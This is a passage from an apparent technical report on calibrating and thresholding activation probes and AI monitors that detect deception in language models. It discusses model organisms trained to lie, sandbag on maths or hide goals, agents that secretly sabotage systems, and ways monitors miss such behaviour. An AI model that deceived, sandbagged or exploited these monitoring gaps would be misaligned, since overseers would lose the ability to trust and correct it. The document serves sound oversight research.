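The sum runs over the bins, where n_b is the number of responses in bin b, d_b is the share of them that are deceptive, s_b is their mean score, and N is the total number of responses. For the table, the ECE is 0.40 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.13, so the scores are off by 13 percentage points on average.

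That average can hide the errors that matter most to a reviewer. In the top bin, where most flags would come from, the gap is 0.30. If we add 900 honest responses that all score close to 0, the ECE falls to 0.013, which looks excellent, but a response that scores 0.9 is still deceptive only 60% of the time. Deception is probably rare in ordinary use, so a low ECE may be poor evidence that high scores are well calibrated.

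The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (s − y)², where s is a response's score and y is 1 if the response is deceptive and 0 if it is honest. Lower is better, and scoring every response 0.5 gives 0.25. If every response in the table has its bin's mean score, the Brier score is 0.194. Scoring all 100 responses 0.27, the overall share that are deceptive, would give 0.197, so the scores in the table are barely better than a constant when read as probabilities. Replacing each score with the observed share in its bin would lower the Brier score to 0.161, so the scores contain useful information but are on the wrong scale.

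The constant score of 0.27 has an ECE of 0, although it can't distinguish one response from another. Partly for this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the Brier score as a main measure and ECE as a secondary one. The paper is about AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers.

### Good ranking with bad calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if the scores are all much too high or much too low. Suppose 100 honest responses all score 0.80 and 100 deceptive ones all score 0.90. Every deceptive response outscores every honest one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But if the scores are read as probabilities of deception, they are 0.80 too high for the honest responses and 0.10 too low for the deceptive ones, so the ECE is 0.45, the average of the two errors.

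In practice, too, one detector can match or beat another on AUROC and still be worse calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe on a language model's activations with the model's stated confidence as estimates of whether its forecast is right. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the probe's ECE was 0.044 and the stated confidence's was 0.093. *HalluScan* (2026) tested detectors of false statements that language models make up. The best-calibrated detector had an ECE of 0.083 but an AUROC of only 0.527, while another had a better AUROC of 0.638 but an ECE of 0.372. The high AUROCs that researchers report for deception probes are therefore no evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of deception.

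### Recalibrating the scores

If a probe ranks responses well but its scores can't be read as probabilities, researchers can convert them with either of the two standard methods, Platt scaling or isotonic regression. Both need labelled deceptive and honest responses that were not used to train the probe.

Platt scaling first converts each score s to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 2.2. It then finds two numbers, a and b, for the formula

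new score = σ(a × log-odds + b)

where σ is the same function that the probe uses to produce its scores. The method chooses the a and b that make the known labels most probable. Changing b moves all the scores up or down, and changing a spreads them out or draws them together. For the table above, a is 0.59 and b is −0.89. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.60, 0.7 becomes 0.40, and 0.1 stays at 0.10, which matches the observed shares. Real data rarely fit so neatly, and a fair test would use different responses from the ones that set a and b. A simpler version, temperature scaling, keeps b at 0 and adjusts only a.

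Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of deception never falls as the score rises, not that it follows a particular formula. The method lists the labelled responses from lowest to highest score, writing 1 for a deceptive response and 0 for an honest one. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and gives both their average, repeating this until the values never fall.

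For the ten responses A to J from the first section, the values from the lowest score to the highest are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Merging leaves four steps: 0 for J and I, one third for H, G and F, two thirds for E, D and C, and 1 for B and A. A new response with a score of 0.92 would get a probability of 100% based on only two responses. Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, but it needs many more labels than Platt scaling, which estimates only two numbers.

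Neither method can reverse the order of two responses. The Platt formula rises with the score as long as a is positive, and the isotonic steps never go down. Recalibration therefore can't fix a probe that scores honest responses higher than lies. Isotonic regression can create ties, as it does for C, D and E, and these may change the AUROC slightly.

### Calibration studies of probes

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to classify answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect. They had a language model rewrite the questions and answers in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and casual. They trained the probes only on the textbook style. Over the 16 combinations of model and style, the raw scores had a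 mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.341. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.135 and isotonic regression to 0.234. After Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations had an ECE below 0.05, the conventional threshold for good calibration.

In one example, a statistics question about p-values, a probe scored the wrong answer 1.000 for correctness and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these scores to 0.795 and 0.249, but the wrong answer still ranked higher.

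The raw error is far too large to be due to chance, but chance may explain some of the error that remained after Platt scaling. The team tested each combination on about 100 answers, sorted into ten bins. In a bin of ten answers with a true share of 50%, the observed share will differ from 50% by about 12 points on average by chance. A perfectly calibrated probe could easily show an ECE of around 0.1 in such a test.

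The team also had only about 100 answers for fitting each conversion, which probably explains why isotonic regression did worse. Isotonic regression can do very well with more labels. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) used 1,000 labelled examples to recalibrate a language model's confidence in its ratings of emotional arousal in text. In one case, the ECE fell from 0.334 to 0.019 with Platt scaling and to 0.001 with isotonic regression.

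Probe scores can also be too low. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise those that could lead to serious harm. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, using GPT-4o's ratings as labels. Most of the calibration curves lay above the diagonal, meaning that the scores were lower than the actual share of high-stakes conversations. Calibration was especially poor on two datasets, though one of them had few examples per bin. Because of this miscalibration, when the team passed uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more compute, it chose those with scores closest to the median rather than to 0.5. Since probe scores can err in either direction, a reviewer can't correct them by discounting every score by a fixed amount.

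Some probes are well calibrated from the start. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.010 or less for probes that detect machine-written text, on all four subsets of a benchmark. The forecasting probe's scores were also close to the observed frequencies, at least on questions like those it was built for.

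Calibration often gets worse when the data change. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) built a probe for models that answer questions about video. It estimates whether the video so far has shown the evidence needed to answer. The table compares the raw ECE of this probe and two others on familiar and unfamiliar data.

| Study | What the probe estimates | ECE on familiar data | ECE on unfamiliar data |
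|---|---|---|---|
| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* | whether a forecast is right | 0.044 | 0.064 and 0.140 (questions from other news sources) |
| Mishra and colleagues | whether a medical answer is correct | 0.231 (textbook style) | 0.356 to 0.400 (three other styles) |
| Ben-Ami and colleagues | whether the evidence has appeared | 0.104 to 0.144 | 0.334 and 0.808 (two outside benchmarks) |

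### Almost no data on deception probes

None of these probes is designed to detect deception. Researchers have published almost no calibration data for deception probes, and usually report AUROC, recall or balanced accuracy instead.

In the closest example, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible but incorrect ones, then trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. The probes' reliability diagrams follow the diagonal closely for all five models.

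This is weak support for reading a deception score as a probability. The probes separated the two copies almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. When classes are that easy to separate, a probe can give nearly every example a score close to 0 or 1 and be right, so the test is little help in interpreting a score of 0.6 or 0.8. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, and scores that rank examples barely better than chance can't justify confident percentages. She also found that probes could distinguish two copies fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty, so fine-tuning alone leaves a strong trace. She does not claim that the models knew the right answers, and she calls the behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" to distinguish it from strategic deception.

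*WOLF* (2025) reports rare calibration figures for judgements about deception, though the judgements come from AI agents rather than a probe. The agents play Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their role, and rate how suspicious they find one another. When these ratings are treated as probabilities of deception, their Brier scores are between 0.26 and 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always answering 50%.

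### Why recalibration fails on new data

Recalibration measures how often responses with a given score were deceptive in one dataset. The resulting probabilities are accurate on new data only if those frequencies stay the same. A different base rate of deception changes them, although reviewers who know the new rate can correct for that. The frequencies can also change if the model tells a different kind of lie or if the honest responses cover different subjects.

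The effect can be large. On one outside benchmark, the video probe's average score was 0.94, but the evidence had appeared in only 13% of cases. This 0.81 gap accounts for the whole ECE. The probe still ranked the cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on that benchmark. Ben-Ami and colleagues then used labels from just eight videos to shift all the scores by the same amount in log-odds. This raised the share of correct yes-or-no decisions from 14% to 86%, which is still no better than always answering "not yet" (87%). On datasets where the base rate had not changed, the same kind of adjustment made the decisions slightly worse.

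Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can repair a probe's scores in every case by studying unlabelled responses from actual use. Suppose that every response in use gets the same score, and consider two cases, one where a quarter of the responses are deceptive and one where three quarters are. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method must give the same probability in both, and it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

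A method can do better if its builders can defend an assumption about what has changed. If only the mix of inputs has changed, they can give more weight to the old labelled examples that resemble the new inputs. This requires some overlap between the old and new inputs. When the researchers moved AI judges between eight kinds of task, a simple classifier could typically tell the old text from the new perfectly, and the weighting made no difference. A correction that assumed that only the base rate had changed made the Brier score worse on average.

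Calibrating with a few labels from the new task helped more than calibrating on the old task. Temperature scaling with 16 new-task labels improved the Brier score over the raw scores by 0.171 on average, but made it worse in 9% of cases. Platt scaling fitted on the old task improved it by 0.052 and made it worse in 34% of cases. The old-task fits used only 24 examples each, which probably caused some of their failures.

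Deception reviewers will find useful labels harder to collect. If 1% of responses are deceptive, a random sample of 16 has an 85% chance of containing no deceptive responses. Reviewers would have to sample high-scoring responses more heavily and correct for this in the calculation. They would also need a reliable way to decide which responses were deceptive, which is often the hardest part.

### Checks without labels from actual use

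Some checks can still reveal a problem before anyone has labelled a response from actual use.

- **Compare the mean score with a plausible base rate.** Afrin and Shihab prove that the calibration error is at least as large as the difference between the mean score and the true share of positive cases. If a probe's scores average 0.40 and reviewers are confident that fewer than 5% of responses are deceptive, the error must be above 0.35.
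- **Compare the data.** If the scores in use have a very different distribution from those in the test, or if a simple classifier can easily tell the two sets of text apart, the test may not apply.
- **Reword the responses.** A change of style that keeps the meaning should not change the score much. The medical probes became less well calibrated when only the style changed.
- **Score responses that are known to be honest.** Researchers can give the model simple tasks with checkable answers, in the same format as its real work. High scores on correct, straightforward answers would show that the probe responds to something other than deception.

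Passing these checks does not establish that the percentages are right. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which half the cases score 0.25 and half score 0.75. The scores are calibrated on the old data but reversed on the new data, where cases scoring 0.75 are positive only a quarter of the time. The distribution of scores and the overall base rate are the same in both datasets, so detecting the difference requires labels.

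### Percentages and percentiles

A percentile is the share of comparison responses that score lower than the response under review. It requires less evidence than a probability because reviewers can calculate it without any examples of deception. Recalibrating every score with Platt scaling would not change the percentile.

Suppose the comparison set contains 999 honest responses from the same coding agent. If a new response is also honest and is exchangeable with the others, meaning that only chance distinguishes it from them, its probe score has a 1% chance of ranking among the top ten of the 1,000. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which uses a model's internal activations to attach error guarantees to the model's answers, also relies on exchangeability.

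The percentile describes how unusual a score would be for an honest response. Even if the agent never lies, about one response in 100 will score at or above the 99th percentile, so a score that high does not mean there is a 99% chance that the response is a lie. The chance of deception also depends on how common lies are and how highly they score.

Researchers already report some probe scores relative to other scores. Natarajan and colleagues plot deception scores after subtracting the median score on everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues sometimes score the same conversation twice, once ending in "Yes" and once in "No", and subtract one score from the other. This removes any part of the score that comes from the context alone, but the difference is not a probability either.

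A percentile can mislead if the comparison set is wrong. With the Apollo probe, an honest answer about fraud could look extreme next to recipes and travel plans. A better comparison set would contain honest responses to similar tasks. The size of the set also matters, because 100 responses can't support a claim about the 99.9th percentile.

The report must also state what it is ranking, such as individual token scores or the average scores of whole replies. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the Apollo probe, they found that the released code set its threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores instead of reply averages. After they corrected this, recall on one roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

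Percentiles are also useful only if the probe ranks responses correctly in the new setting. The video probe did this reasonably well, but the medical probes did not. When Mishra and colleagues applied their probes to a second collection of exam questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.60. A percentile from such a probe still describes the score accurately, but it provides almost no evidence about the answer.

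A percentage is justified when reviewers have labelled responses from the same model, with the same kind of task and possible deception, that were not used to fit or recalibrate the probe. There must be enough labelled responses near the score in question, and their base rate of deception must match that of the responses under review or be corrected for the difference. If 24 of 40 such responses with similar scores were deceptive, a report could give a probability of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. The published evidence does not yet support such a figure for deception probes in ordinary use. Until developers collect this data, it is more accurate to show the score as a percentile against a named set of honest responses.

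## What is lost when a score becomes a yes-or-no verdict?

A reviewer has to either act on a response or leave it alone, so at some point the score has to become a yes or a no. Developers usually convert scores in advance by choosing a threshold, and reviewers may then see only the flags. Developers can base the threshold on how many false flags reviewers can handle or on how much harm each kind of error does.

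### Choosing a threshold

To set the false-positive rate in advance, developers score a reference set of honest responses and place the threshold so that only a small share, often 1%, score above it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this with everyday chat, and Cooney and colleagues followed them for every detector they trained. The method needs no examples of deception, and it suits reviewers with little time. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that recall at a 1% false-positive rate can matter more than AUROC where monitoring is costly.

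The threshold depends on the few honest responses with the highest scores, so a small reference set makes it imprecise. If ten of 1,000 reference responses score above the threshold, the true rate for new responses of the same kind is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. If one of 100 does, the range is 0.2% to 5.4%.

A fixed false-positive rate also ignores what a missed lie costs. Suppose that a probe gives a calibrated probability p that a response is deceptive, that a false alarm costs F, and that a missed lie costs M. Flagging the response has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

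(1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If a false alarm wastes one hour of a reviewer's time and a missed lie costs 19 hours of repairs, the threshold is 1 / 20, or 5%. A response with a 30% chance of being deceptive should get a flag, since the expected cost is 0.7 hours with a flag and 5.7 hours without. Now suppose that a flag suspends the agent, and that a wrongful suspension costs 57 hours. The threshold rises to 57 / 76, or 75%, and the same response should not get a flag. (The rule for investigations in the first section, p > c / L, is a special case, where F is the cost c of an investigation and M is L − c, the extra cost of missing the lie instead of investigating it.)

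A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the scores are calibrated and false alarms and misses are equally harmful. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training and found that a threshold of 0.01 gave the best F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. F1 was 0.848 at that threshold and 0.793 at the default of 0.5.

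When scores are not calibrated, developers can still weight the errors on labelled responses by how bad they are and pick the threshold with the lowest total. If a missed lie is five times as bad as a false alarm, a threshold of 0.70 gives the ten responses from the first section a total of 11, from one false alarm and two misses. A threshold of 0.25 gives a total of 3, from three false alarms and no misses. If a false alarm is five times as bad as a missed lie, those totals become 7 and 15, and a threshold of 0.85 is better than either, with a total of 3 from three misses and no false alarms. Half of the ten responses were deceptive, so developers would have to reweight the errors for a setting where lies are rarer.

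### A mistake in the Apollo threshold

Even a simple rule can be coded incorrectly. The Apollo probe's code pooled the tokens from all the replies and took the 99th percentile of that pool, which was a mistake. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the probe's published performance only by copying this mistake. Correcting it lowered recall on the roleplaying dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

Recall fell, so the original threshold must have been too low. A toy example with 100 honest replies shows one way this can happen.

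| Honest replies | Tokens in each | Token scores | Average score of each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 long replies | 200 | four at 0.30, the rest at 0.10 | about 0.10 |
| 5 short replies | 5 | identical within each reply | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 |

Of the 19,025 tokens in the pool, 25 score above 0.30, all from the short replies, and another 380 score exactly 0.30. The top 1% of the pool is about 190 tokens, so the 99th percentile is 0.30. But all five short replies average more than 0.30, so this threshold flags 5% of honest replies instead of 1%. The correct threshold is 0.70, which only one honest reply exceeds. If ten deceptive replies have averages from 0.35 to 0.95, and seven of them are above 0.70, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.70 lowers recall from 100% to 70%.

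Short replies count as much as long ones when each reply is weighted equally, but they hardly affect a pool of tokens. The pooled threshold can also be too high if all replies are equally long and each contains a few extreme tokens, because averaging over each reply smooths out those tokens' scores.

The mistake had no effect on AUROC, so checking the ranking would not have revealed it. Cooney and colleagues add that the probe's builders had found the choice of threshold unstable, because small changes, such as using a different layer, caused large changes in recall.

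### Good rankings with poor verdicts

On the organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, the Apollo probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of only 0.52. This means that on a typical organism, the probe flagged lies only four percentage points more often than honest answers. The scores contained information about which answers were lies, but almost none of it remained after they were converted to flags.

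The threshold may have been in the wrong place for these organisms, or it may have been too strict for such a weak ranking. If honest and deceptive scores form two bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.75, the best possible threshold gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. A threshold that flags exactly 1% of honest answers would then catch fewer than one lie in ten, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is close to that, so the probe could have scored this low even if its false-positive rate had stayed at 1%.

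The Did-You-Lie probe had the same AUROC and the same target of flagging 1% of honest answers, but its balanced accuracy was 0.65. Under the bell-curve assumption, it must have flagged at least 13% of honest answers to reach that figure. Its threshold probably did shift, which raised its balanced accuracy, but reviewers who had planned for 1% would have had far more false flags.

Hollinsworth and colleagues give both figures for their axial probe on eight organisms. They set a separate threshold for each organism so that the probe would flag at most 2% of its honest answers.

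| What the organism hides | AUROC | Share of lies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| It promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% |
| It steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% |
| It flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| It invents citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| It promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% |
| It assumes that the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| It assumes that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
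| It underperforms on maths | 0.63 | 5% |

The probe separated lies from honest answers better for the self-promoting organism than for the one that assumes a female user, yet it caught a much smaller share of the self-promoting organism's lies. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a strict threshold flags only the highest-scoring answers. A few honest answers with very high scores can force the threshold above most of the lies while barely changing the AUROC.

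The same thing happened when the team compared probes with language models that read an agent's transcript. In BashArena, a test where some agents secretly sabotage the computer system they are working on, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.976 and the team's EFC probe, another multi-layer design, had 0.980. At a 1% false-positive rate, Haiku caught 35% of the deceptive steps and the probe caught 73%. GPT-6.1 Sol had an AUROC of 0.937 on the same agent but flagged nothing at that rate. It gave some honest steps its maximum score, and its provider blocked others, which the team also counted as maximum scores. Together these made up more than 1% of the honest steps, so any threshold that flagged sabotage would have exceeded the 1% limit.

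### Thresholds on new data

A threshold keeps its false-positive rate only if honest responses in deployment score like those in the reference set. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, describes a direct test in which researchers set the threshold on one harmless dataset and measure how much of a second harmless dataset the detector flags at that same threshold. For a deception probe, they could choose a threshold that flags 1% of honest responses in everyday chat and apply it to 300 honest reports from coding agents. If it flagged 24 of them, the false-positive rate for that kind of work would be about 8%.

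In several tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues reused thresholds set on data like their probes' training data, and most of the results are encouraging. In their comparison of two organisms that deny the same hidden goal, the axial probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. In a test where a hint led models to change their answers, a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest responses flagged 0 to 7% of them and caught 53 to 97% of the lies on all but the smallest models. On the smallest model in each of two families, the axial and EFC probes flagged 20 to 97% of honest answers. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a threshold that works on a large model will work on a small one from the same developer.

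A carried-over threshold can also miss lies that the probe ranks well. On politically sensitive questions to Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, all four of the team's probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98. With the carried-over threshold, the axial and EFC probes caught every deceptive answer and flagged no honest ones, but the linear probe caught only 17%. (The AUROC uses the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores, while the threshold applies to the "Yes" score alone.)

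The team's headline results on agents use a more favourable method. For SHADE-Arena and BashArena, they set each threshold on the same honest steps they used for testing, so the false-positive rate was 1% by construction. For the largest Qwen agent in SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe caught 73% of deceptive steps at a 1% false-positive rate and 94% at 5%. These figures allow a fair comparison between detectors, but they do not predict the false-positive rate in a new deployment, where developers would have to set the threshold before they had labelled steps from it.

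A per-step error rate can also mislead a reviewer who judges whole episodes. BashArena episodes by the largest Qwen agent averaged about 66 steps. If 1% of honest steps were falsely flagged and the errors were independent, 48% of honest episodes of that length would contain at least one false flag. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower the figure. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that long episodes produced false positives when they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, so they switched to a narrower question about a hidden side task. Honest agents in BashArena often edit firewall settings for their work, and some briefly disable the firewall, so a broad question could easily cause legitimate work to be flagged.

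The best threshold for related classifiers can vary widely. For one model in Mishra and colleagues' medical study, the threshold that maximised recall minus the false-positive rate ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested a fake-news classifier on unfamiliar topics. The classifier kept much of its ranking ability, but its yes-or-no decisions became unusable without recalibration on labelled articles from the new topics, which a real deployment would not have. Part of that failure occurred because fake articles were rarer in the new data.

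### Scores near the line and far from it

Even a well-placed threshold discards information. Consider the 100 invented responses from the calibration section, with a threshold of 0.6.

| Score range | Responses | Share deceptive | Verdict | Share deceptive for that verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 40 | 10% | no flag | 16% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 20% | no flag | 16% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 30% | no flag | 16% |
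| 0.6 to 0.8 | 10 | 40% | flag | 53% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 20 | 60% | flag | 53% |

Two flagged responses can differ by twenty percentage points and get the same verdict, while responses just above and just below the line differ by only ten points and get opposite verdicts. A reviewer with time for only 20 investigations would want to investigate the top group, where 12 responses are deceptive. With only the verdicts, the reviewer would have to pick 20 of the 30 flagged responses at random, and would find between 10 and 11 deceptive ones on average.

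The loss is modest on average. Using the deceptive share for each of the five score ranges lowered the Brier score from 0.197 to 0.161. Using only the shares for flagged and unflagged responses lowered it to 0.167, about five sixths of the same improvement. But this holds only if reviewers know that 53% of flagged responses and 16% of unflagged ones were deceptive. A reviewer who takes a flag to mean "lying" and no flag to mean "honest" will make much worse estimates than the flags could support.

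The loss is larger when people use one flag for several decisions. With the costs given earlier, the probability of deception should be above 5% to justify a check and above 75% to justify a suspension. A flag set at 5% is far too weak to justify a suspension, and a reviewer who sees only the flag can't tell which responses are above 75%.

### No flag does not mean honest

With a strict threshold, many lies go unflagged. The axial probe's median recall on the eight organisms was 40%. Out of 100 lies and 100 honest denials, a probe with that recall and a 2% false-positive rate would leave 60 lies and 98 honest denials unflagged. An unflagged denial would then have a 38% chance of being a lie, down from 50% before the test.

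To bring that chance below 5% from the same starting point, the probe would have to catch about 95% of such lies. Only the results for the Bird Labs organism come close. Cooney and colleagues propose a contest to estimate how often a detector misses lies, which would help support claims about a model's beliefs. One team would build lying models, and another would try to detect the lies at an acceptable false-positive rate. The first team would have to put at least as much pressure on the detector as training a leading model would. The researchers don't expect anyone to be able to support such claims with high confidence yet.

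A missing flag can mean that nothing assessed the response. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to monitor 21,720 steps by the largest Qwen agent, and Claude's provider's safety filter blocked 3,434 of the requests. The filter blocked about half of the deceptive steps and 5% of the honest ones. When the team counted blocked steps as unflagged, the monitor's AUROC fell to chance or below, because deceptive steps were blocked much more often. The team instead gave blocked steps the highest suspicion score. This made better use of the information that a step had been blocked, but no threshold could then keep false positives to 1%, since 5% of honest steps had the maximum score.

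### When a yes-or-no output is enough

Binary output has advantages. The probes in BashArena scored 191,046 steps for one agent alone, more than any team of reviewers could weigh individually. A fixed threshold also treats equal scores the same way, whoever is on duty, and makes people easier to hold to account. If a developer has committed in writing to pausing a release whenever a score passes a certain value, it can't decide after seeing the score that the value was too low, and an outsider can check later whether it kept the commitment.

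These advantages matter most when every flag leads to the same easy, reversible step, such as saving a transcript for a person to read. The harm from a false alarm should be similar across cases, as should the harm from a missed deception. The developers should have checked the threshold on honest responses from the same model and kind of task. The threshold should also apply to the unit that triggers the action, whether that is a token, a reply, a step or an episode. If the system stores the score behind each flag, a person who takes over the case can still use it for a decision where false alarms and misses do different amounts of harm.

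The case for using a yes-or-no verdict is much weaker for an accusation of lying or a claim about a whole model. These decisions are rare enough that someone can study the scores, and mistakes have serious consequences.

### A third outcome

A system could also report "no reliable reading", meaning that reviewers should not count the probe's output for or against the response. This differs from a middling score. If a calibrated probe gives a response a 50% chance of being deceptive, the reading is reliable and the evidence is evenly balanced. Even a score of 0.95 may be weak evidence of deception if nobody has tested the probe on that model.

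For middling scores, the cost rule extends easily. Suppose that reviewers can order a second check that costs R and always finds the truth. It is worth ordering when R is less than both p × M, the expected cost of leaving the response alone, and (1 − p) × F, the expected cost of flagging it. That gives a range:

R / M < p < 1 − R / F

If each error wastes ten hours and the check takes two, reviewers should order the check whenever p is between 20% and 80%. This rule assumes that p is correct, so it doesn't help when readings are unreliable.

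Marking a reading as unreliable requires a different trigger. The simplest is a technical failure, such as a blocked request, a truncated response or a missing score. Another is a model or task on which developers have not tested the threshold. That rule would have excluded the small models on which the probes flagged most of the honest answers.

Developers could also mix in control responses that they know are honest. If a threshold is meant to flag 1% of honest responses but flags 8 of 100 controls, chance would produce a result that bad only about once in 100,000 trials. The system should then withhold verdicts on that kind of work until someone resets the threshold. This check would catch an excess of false flags, but developers would need to mix in known lies to catch an excess of missed lies.

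Unusual-looking text may be a poor trigger for withholding a probe's verdict. Mishra and colleagues found that distance from the training data did not predict when their probes would fail. Questions written by real patients were further from the training set than a second collection of exam questions by every surface measure. Yet the probes on the two larger models had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.70 on the patients' questions, while those on all four models had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60 on the exam questions. A system that withheld its verdict on unfamiliar text would have discarded the better readings.

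Disagreement between two detectors is another possible trigger, but agreement does not show that either is right. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the axial probe with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 13 of the maths organism's 282 denials and the oracle flagged 18. Both left most of the denials unflagged, and if those denials were lies, both were wrong.

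A third outcome is also useful only if people don't count it as one of the other two. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a language model label agents' steps, and they counted the steps it called undecidable as benign. They later gave the model the full transcript for a sample of SHADE-Arena steps that deliberately over-represented undecidable ones. About 10% of the labels moved towards sabotage, and nearly all of those steps had previously been labelled undecidable. Undecidable steps were rare enough that this hardly affected the overall results.

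Developers should therefore say who follows up when a probe gives no reliable reading, and report how often that happens. If they don't report how often, a probe can look better just by withholding verdicts on hard cases. For example, if it withholds a verdict on 40 of 100 lies and catches 57 of the other 60, its recall is 95% on the lies it judged but 57% on all the lies.

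## How often is a flagged response really deceptive?

A probe's positive predictive value is the share of its flagged responses that are deceptive. It depends on the probe's recall and false-positive rate, but often depends more on the base rate, which is the share of all reviewed responses that are deceptive.

### Counting the flags

Suppose a probe screens 100,000 responses, of which 1 in 1,000 is deceptive. The probe has a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 73.2%, the corrected figure for the Apollo probe on one roleplaying dataset.

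| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 73 | 999 | 1,072 |
| No flag | 27 | 98,901 | 98,928 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 73 of the 1,072 flagged responses (6.8%) are deceptive. The probe wrongly flags one honest response in 100, but honest responses outnumber deceptive ones 999 to 1, so most flags are false.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result as a formula. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate π,

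positive predictive value = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The numerator is the share of all responses that get a correct flag, and the denominator is the share that get any flag.

If 1 in 10 responses is deceptive, the same probe produces 7,320 true flags and 900 false ones, so 89% of its flags are right. If the base rate stays at 1 in 1,000 but the false-positive rate rises to 3%, the probe produces 73 true flags and 2,997 false ones, so only 2.4% are right. Cooney and colleagues point out that balanced accuracy does not depend on the mix of lies and honest answers in a test. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it is 86.1% whether 1 in 10 responses is deceptive or 1 in 1,000. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but reviewers can't use it to work out how many flags to believe.

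A probe with a low positive predictive value can still be worth using. In the first section's example, an investigation takes one hour and an undetected lie takes 50 hours to repair. Checking all 1,072 flags then takes less than 15 hours for each lie found. With a false-positive rate of 3%, this rises to 42 hours per lie, not counting any effect of so many false flags on reviewers' attention.

The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged responses that are honest. Here it is 99.97%, only slightly above the 99.9% that a probe would get by never flagging anything, since 99.9% of all the responses are honest. The absence of a flag lowers the chance of deception from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,700. When 1 in 10 responses is deceptive, it lowers the chance from 10% to 2.9%, and 2,680 deceptive responses go unflagged.

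### The polygraph calculation

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same arithmetic to the screening of US government employees. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90 (equivalent to AUROC, and higher than the Council thought a real polygraph could achieve). With a threshold that catches eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. With a stricter threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

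Police usually test people they already suspect, which makes it more likely that someone who fails is lying. The National Research Council considered a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of all liars. Of the people who fail, 81% are lying if half of those tested are guilty, but only 0.4% are if 1 in 1,000 is guilty. *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the council's report, compares the effect of the base rate with that of accuracy. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a test that catches half of the liars produces 545 false positives for each true one if its accuracy index is 0.60, and 70 if it is 0.90. Raising the base rate to 1 in 2 while keeping the index at 0.60 cuts the 545 to about one false positive for every two true ones.

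The council was also worried about people who pass. Its committee met officials in several agencies and found that many believed passing a polygraph "clears" a person of suspicion. Under a lenient threshold, almost everyone passes, including most spies, so agencies learn little from a pass beyond what they already knew, which is that spies are rare. The council recommended that if agencies use the polygraph at all, they treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against an employee.

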